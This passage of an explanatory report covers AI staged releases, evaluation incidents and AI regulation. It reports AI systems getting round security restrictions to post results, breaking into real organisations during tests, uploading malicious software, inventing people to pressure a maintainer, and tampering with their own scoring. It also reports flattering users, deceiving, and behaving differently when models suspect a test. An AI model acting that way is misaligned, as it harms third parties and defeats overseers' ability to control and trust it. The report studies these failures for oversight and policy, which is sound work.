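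2. It gives the model to a small number of people, often its own staff or a sample of its users.
3. If nothing serious goes wrong, it releases the model more widely and monitors what happens.
4. When a problem appears, it corrects the model, restricts access or withdraws it.
5. It adds a test for that problem and uses it on the next model.

Drug companies also test their products in stages, but an AI company usually decides for itself when to move to the next one.

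### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI first tried a staged release with GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs of English. In February 2019 it published only a version about a twelfth of the full size, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August, while outside researchers studied how convincing readers found the text and how easily software could detect it. It published the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

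These stages limited how powerful the model was, but anyone could download each version and keep it. With GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and let approved customers use it over the internet, so it could watch for misuse and cut off users' access. ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, also runs on computers OpenAI controls.

*How we think about safety and alignment* explains why OpenAI releases AI systems to learn from their use. The company used to expect a sudden jump from AI that solved toy problems to AI that could change the world. The only way to prepare for such a jump was to treat weak models as if they were dangerous, which is how OpenAI now explains its caution over GPT-2. It has since come to expect a series of smaller steps, so it thinks the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It also thinks frequent releases give society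 time to adapt and let people enjoy the benefits sooner.

This argument works only if lessons learned from one model still hold for the next. OpenAI accepts that such lessons are "useful but not definitive", and Yudkowsky and Soares think these lessons will no longer hold once an AI is strong enough to seize power. OpenAI also says it might keep a very dangerous model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only the technologies the model helped develop.

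Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, worked on the GPT-2 release and disputes the company's account of it. He thinks the caution was justified at the time and was itself an example of iterative deployment. According to Fortune (2025), he also worries that OpenAI now leans towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That would put the burden of proof on people who want to delay a release, who might not be able to get such evidence until the model is released. But OpenAI also says in its statement that the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised.

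### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users soon noticed that the new version praised almost any idea they suggested, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it even supported delusions and destructive plans. AI researchers call this flattery sycophancy.

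OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it, as it explained in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly help for malicious users, and answers about subjects such as suicide | No test for sycophancy |
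| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it was slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

The company trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. A larger trial probably wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the flattery.

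OpenAI's staff had been discussing sycophancy for some time, but the release process didn't cover it. The company already knew that a model could be too flattering, but it learned from the public that this particular update was. A suitable test might have shown this first.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, began restoring the previous version on Monday, and finished about 24 hours later. The correction was quick because OpenAI controlled the computers and the fault was easy to see. Subtler flattery might have lasted for months, since people are unlikely to report a chatbot for encouraging their delusions. Restoring the old version couldn't undo any decisions that people had already made on the faulty version's advice.

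Afterwards OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a release even when it couldn't measure them precisely, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It also realised that many people were now asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year before. Testers could not have learned this by examining the model, because it was about how people used it.

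### A trial inside OpenAI

A company can also learn from use without involving the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some of the company's staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when a security restriction blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

In one case, staff told the model to share the results of an experiment only on the company's internal messaging system. But the instructions for the public project it was working on said to post results to the project, so the model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions and posted them there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries to the project cited it. The results were harmless, but if they had been dangerous, closing the post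 would have been too late.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also built a monitor that examines a series of actions together, because each action can look acceptable on its own. When the company replayed some earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged the remainder minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

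This is a good example of a small, reversible trial. But several weeks is a short record, and replaying old failures can't show whether the safeguards would catch new ones.

### Security tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and nine days later it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests.

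In these tests, an AI acts as an attacker and tries to find a hidden piece of data on a practice computer. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's set-up had left it connected. Anthropic had also switched off the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard when measuring what a model can do.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) gives more detail and adds a fourth incident. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 systems installed it from there. The model then got into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to its fictional target's, and deleted some of the company's records. An unreleased research model stopped its attack when it realised that its surroundings were real, but in most of Anthropic's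 reruns it carried on.

Anthropic at first thought that these were mainly operational failures and that the models had believed they were in a simulation. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not change Mythos 5's behavior much, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were reckless in pursuing their task. Engineers who accepted the first explanation might have fixed the internet connection and left the models as they were.

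The fourth incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. The record had existed all along, but nobody had checked it, as happened with the eggshells thinned by DDT. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident that July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given the models it was testing internet access to see what they could do. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within an hour. It found no resulting harm, but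 said the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

The incident began four days after OpenAI's disclosure, too soon for AISI to have changed its practice in response. AISI had accepted the risk of giving weaker models internet access and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

Nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, which AISI tested 43 times, so the model misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs. At that rate, ten runs under the same conditions would have about a 90 per cent chance of revealing the problem. Anthropic's simulation of its own Mythos 5 incident produced severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time. The earlier tests therefore probably missed the behaviour because nobody had tried those conditions, rather than because it was rare. Anthropic says it had never tested a security exercise with mixed signs of whether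 it was real and no permitted solution.

The evaluators learned what to test from the incidents, which is some evidence for learning by use. But once they had thought of the conditions, they could reproduce the behaviour in a simulation, so this isn't evidence that they needed real victims.

Anthropic also tested one possible cause in the laboratory by training a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the trained model attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring, while the original model did nothing as severe. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concludes that rewarding cheating can make a model willing to do harm to complete a task, though Anthropic doesn't think this is the only cause.

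Both organisations changed their procedures. Anthropic now asks its partners to check that a test is isolated and solvable, tell the model what is off limits, and monitor it in real time. AISI requires evaluators to justify any internet access. Two newer Claude models took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of Anthropic's simulated incidents, an improvement but still a high rate.

### Holding models back

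Developers sometimes act on a test result before the public is harmed. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training was learning to game its scoring, so the company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. In April it stopped changing its training exercises for about a month while staff checked them. The staff found problems in more than a tenth of the exercises.

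OpenAI gave up more in September 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to block releases over this kind of problem, and it did so here. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the cancellation set it back only weeks.

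On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he called six weeks substantial because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

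The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The estimate is presumably far below six weeks because other companies' work and Anthropic's own smaller experiments will continue in the meantime. The delay could still be useful if it stops someone from stealing the model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the announcement but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

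Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. This gives the company a chance to find a model's faults before the model helps to build its successor. Two weeks would have been long enough to notice the flattery in GPT-4o, which was found in three days, but not the January security incident, which took seven months to find. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

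The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. He supposes that six more generations of self-improving models might be enough to reach the capabilities he worries about, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks.

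### Recall, competition and suspicion

Withdrawing a model works only while the developer controls every copy. If OpenAI had published the flattering GPT-4o for anyone to download, people could have kept using it indefinitely. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards. In October 2026 AISI reported on protein-design models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. This safeguard was effective but might not survive further training by users. A developer could reduce the danger by offering a model as an online service for some months before publishing it, but it still couldn't correct downloaded copies if it discovered a fault later.

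A company that takes time over testing can fall behind its competitors. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, down from several months. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. That may be true, but automated tests didn't catch the flattering update later that month, and some human testers had noticed something was off.

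In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also warned that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. Faster progress also makes tests go out of date sooner. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

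Models that suspect they are being tested are harder to evaluate. Suppose a model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 1 per cent of the time when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 20 per cent of tests, evaluators will see it misbehave 8.2 per cent of the time. If the next version is suspicious in 90 per cent of tests, the figure falls to 1.9 per cent. The new version looks much safer, but it misbehaves just as often as before when it thinks a situation is real.

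In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI replayed the scenario and found that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is real.

Suspicion could also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after saying that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better when they believe the victims are real. But AISI told Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person, and this didn't reduce the rate of attacks. Evaluators can't assume that suspicion always biases results in the same direction. They could get better evidence by monitoring ordinary use, which gives a model less reason to suspect a test, though a dangerous model might do harm while they watched.

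### AI incident databases

Anthropic found its first three incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one. Public databases are meant to make this kind of learning routine. The AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC, record failures and controversies involving AI so that designers can learn from other people's mistakes. These records can show which harms are possible, but not how often they occur.

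A designer still has to find the relevant cases among thousands. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that compares a planned product with 2,034 past incidents. It looks for similarities in the technology, the setting and the intended users, then suggests the most relevant cases and ways to prevent similar incidents. For example, someone designing a medical chatbot might see an incident in which a different kind of chatbot gave vulnerable people dangerous advice.

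Tang and colleagues asked 21 people familiar with AI to assess a product with the tool. The participants considered a wider range of risks and more often used past incidents to justify their judgments. They also suggested things the tool had overlooked, such as which vulnerable groups a product might affect. In a separate comparison, the tool's recommendations beat those of a generic alternative 86.2 per cent of the time, and 91.4 per cent after the researchers added the participants' suggestions.

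Those percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because a language model judged most of the comparisons. The researchers had also trained the tool to match a language model's ratings of relevance, so the tool may have partly learned to produce what language models rate highly. The evidence from the 21 participants is more direct, but it concerns how they thought about risks. Nobody followed their products to see whether fewer people were harmed.

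An earlier tool, Farsight, showed people relevant incidents while they were designing AI applications. In a study with 42 participants, people became better at identifying possible harms on their own after using it. Incident databases therefore probably help designers anticipate harm, at least when a tool shows them the right cases. Designers may not change their products in response, however. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though its testers had sensed a problem with it.

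## Regulating AI before or after evidence of harm

AI companies mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. A government that wants to intervene has to decide how much evidence of danger to wait for. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

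More than 100 experts helped prepare the report, which recommends no particular policy. The 2025 edition warned that early measures might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. The new edition adds that early measures could become entrenched, which applies Collingridge's point about lock-in to rules as well as technology.

Waiting to regulate AI may not produce much better evidence, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which can make test results less reliable. In 2025, several companies added extra safeguards before releasing models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

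### How much evidence is enough?

Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion and, if a suspected danger is real, prevent $20 billion of damage. The rule is worth having if there is more than a 5 per cent chance that the danger is real, so a government that waits until the danger is probably real will wait too long. But if the rule has only a one-in-four chance of working, the chance that the danger is real has to be above 20 per cent. People can therefore take a danger seriously and still reasonably oppose a rule because they doubt it would work.

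*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence leads governments to neglect some risks altogether. It points out that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence. These examples do not show that everyone who asks for more evidence is stalling.

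Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, are more sympathetic to evidence-based policy, but they also want governments to help produce the evidence. They see expert disagreement about a risk as a reason to speed up research on it. Casper and colleagues likewise think the first aim of regulation should be to make risks easier to study. They list 15 ways to do this, including incident reports and independent risk assessments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends that governments set up reporting by leading developers.

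The two sides therefore agree on a first step, but they could still disagree about what to do while the evidence comes in. Calls for more research can also come to nothing, as they did with leaded petrol. Who supplies the evidence matters too. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes "information capture", in which companies gain control over regulators' decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they provide.

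In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but took decades to spread. They want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and to rely mainly on resilience against catastrophic risks. They oppose drastic measures, such as restricting the technology to a few companies, that are based on the fear of losing control of superintelligent AI. They think that if AI is a normal technology, such measures would make people less safe by concentrating power and weakening resilience.

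The argument still calls for action before anyone gets hurt, since a society has to build resilience in advance. A review in Jotwell adds that the argument is no reason to oppose laws on AI's present harms, such as deepfakes. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first. It still accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because an abnormal technology makes it even more important not to slow work on defences.

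The disagreement matters most for harms that nobody could recover from, because resilience can't help with those.

### What California took from older technologies

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of the most advanced AI models. He then asked a group of experts for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that evidence should include theory, simulations and history as well as observed harm. For example, people could predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage before they had seen one explode.

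The report's main historical cases are the internet, tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1976 computer scientists were already warning that most operating systems were too complex and disorganised to secure easily. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the computers on the internet. It spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris but left the underlying weaknesses in place, and they became entrenched as the internet grew.

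Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s. In 1966 American cigarette packets began to carry a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and weak federal rules prevented states from imposing stronger ones. Fossil fuel companies privately forecast global warming fairly accurately while stressing the uncertainty in public.

The California report concludes that governments should "trust but verify", meaning that companies disclose what they know about their products and outsiders check it. This would have helped with tobacco and fossil fuels, because the companies had the evidence and concealed it. It would help less if a developer doesn't know what its own model will do. The researchers also chose cases where regulation might have changed the outcome, so the cases show that governments have missed chances to act, but not how often early rules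 turn out to be mistakes.

Seat belts, building codes and pesticides are poor evidence for acting before harm occurs, although the report describes them as successes because safety rules didn't ruin those industries. Drivers had been dying in crashes for decades when Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959. The US government required belts in new cars from 1968, but in 1984, 65 per cent of Americans still opposed laws that would make people wear them. The report also says that building codes reached the right balance "through significant trial and error".

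### Laws that apply before anyone is hurt

Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first American law of its kind. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that after the fight over SB 1047, several states' bills had moved from making developers liable for harm towards requiring them to disclose information.

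SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. The state can fine a company that doesn't follow its own framework, but the company largely decides what precautions to put in it.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature narrow it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the final version in March 2026. The law sets fines of up to $1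 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks as well as disclose them. Under the Act's timetable, these duties began in August 2025 and the European Commission's power to fine developers began a year later. The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late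 as December 2027.

| Law or bill | What it requires of leading developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | In force; duties since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar, with reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
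| Illinois SB 315 | Similar, plus annual audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Bill in Congress |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Bill in Congress |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing and standards; possible limits on growth in capabilities | Discussion draft |

All the laws in force apply once a model or its developer is big enough, even if there has been no accident. But the American ones are mainly ways to collect evidence for later rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws' definition of a "critical safety incident" generally requires actual harm, such as death or injury, although it also covers models that deceive their developers to evade controls. An incident in which a model broke into another company's computers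 without hurting anyone might not count. The laws could therefore fail to collect evidence of the kind of near misses that people learn from in aviation.

The state laws also define a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident causes the deaths or damage, so a chatbot that harmed thousands of people one at a time wouldn't qualify.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call California's law an experiment that could inform federal policy. They want the state to get better at evaluating models and to make sure it hears about serious incidents. Several of them also worked on the California report, so they are partly reviewing their own idea.

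### Bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for federal regulation. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, subject advanced models to evaluation, and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. The MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as drug companies must. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people.

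The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that could directly limit the pace of progress. The government's AI testing centre could make companies keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds, which resembles the speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would begin around the start of 2029. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

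Congress also has to decide whether to override state laws. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft released on 4 June 2026, would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought it the best federal framework so far but a net loss as written, because it would block so many state laws. The tobacco case supports his worry. Companies prefer one set of rules to fifty, but different state laws work like parallel trials from which Congress could learn. Congress would learn more if New York hadn't brought so much of its law into line with California's. None of the three later proposals would override stronger state laws.

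### The chatbot lawsuits

Most lawsuits begin after someone has been hurt. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI responded in court that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

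Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), they claim that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

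Courts have an unusually good record of what happened in these cases. Arthur Herbst had to ask women which drugs they had taken 20 years earlier, but a chatbot conversation leaves a transcript. It is harder to show what difference the conversation made. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would die by suicide whatever the chatbot said, so a death after such a conversation doesn't show that the chatbot contributed to it. A few dozen lawsuits also can't show how often chatbots contribute to such deaths.

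Lawsuits are better at revealing what a company knew, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents such as test results and warnings from staff. The California report describes how lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' deception and led to a 1998 settlement under which the companies owed an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. But the settlement came more than four decades after the evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. A settlement can also keep evidence private. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's lawsuit before it went to trial.

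### Have incidents produced law?

Garcia's case did help to produce a law, California's SB 243. She campaigned for the bill with state senator Steve Padilla, who cited her son's death as a reason for it. Newsom signed it in October 2025. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

By contrast, legislators wrote the laws on the most advanced models in response to what those models might do. SB 53's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), cite the California report and advances in what models can do. New York and Illinois followed California's example.

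In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which was exceptionally good at hacking. Bullock describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate afterwards, including among White House officials who had been dismissing the risks for months. Representative Lori Trahan wrote that the model's demonstrated abilities had moved her to back a federal bill. She changed her mind before the incidents that summer.

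| Date in 2026 | Event | Link to an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Great American AI Act draft | None documented; Trahan cited Mythos's abilities |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that models escaped a test | – |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act introduced | Suggested only by timing |
| 30 July – 9 September | Anthropic discloses four break-ins | – |
| 30 September | Six companies sign a White House safety accord | Suggested by timing |
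| 19 November | Outline of the SAFE AI Act | Documented: sponsors cite incidents |
| Early December | MONITOR Act introduced | Documented: its author had cited "rogue" agents |
| 7 December | California bills on self-improving AI | Suggested |

A bill introduced soon after an incident isn't necessarily a response to it. The two bills of 23 July appeared two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The FRONTIER Act came out of the June draft, as *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) explains, so the incident can't have inspired its framework, which the sponsors had already published.

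The link between the incidents and legislation is much clearer by the autumn. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff, who later introduced the MONITOR Act, pointed to developers losing control of AI agents. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups (2026) told the Senate in a letter that the summer's incidents required a strong response. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems". The SAFE AI Act's liability for harm to third parties closely fits those incidents, though nobody has shown that they prompted it.

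Politicians also cite incidents to support bills they already wanted. Schiff wrote that he had been hearing about existential threats from AI for years. The bills may also be stronger because Democrats won control of Congress in the November election.

Attention to AI has not yet produced federal law. Eleven AI bills passed committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Two senators were pressing for a vote on another bill amid what Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, called a panic. Two weeks later the White House chose a voluntary accord, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as sticking to self-regulation. The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026,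 *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

The newest proposals are even more ambitious, which fits Kahn's account of what happens after disasters. On 7 December California legislators introduced bills that include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, as KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports. No such system has yet caused a disaster, so a moratorium would be a much stronger anticipatory measure than anything the state has enacted.
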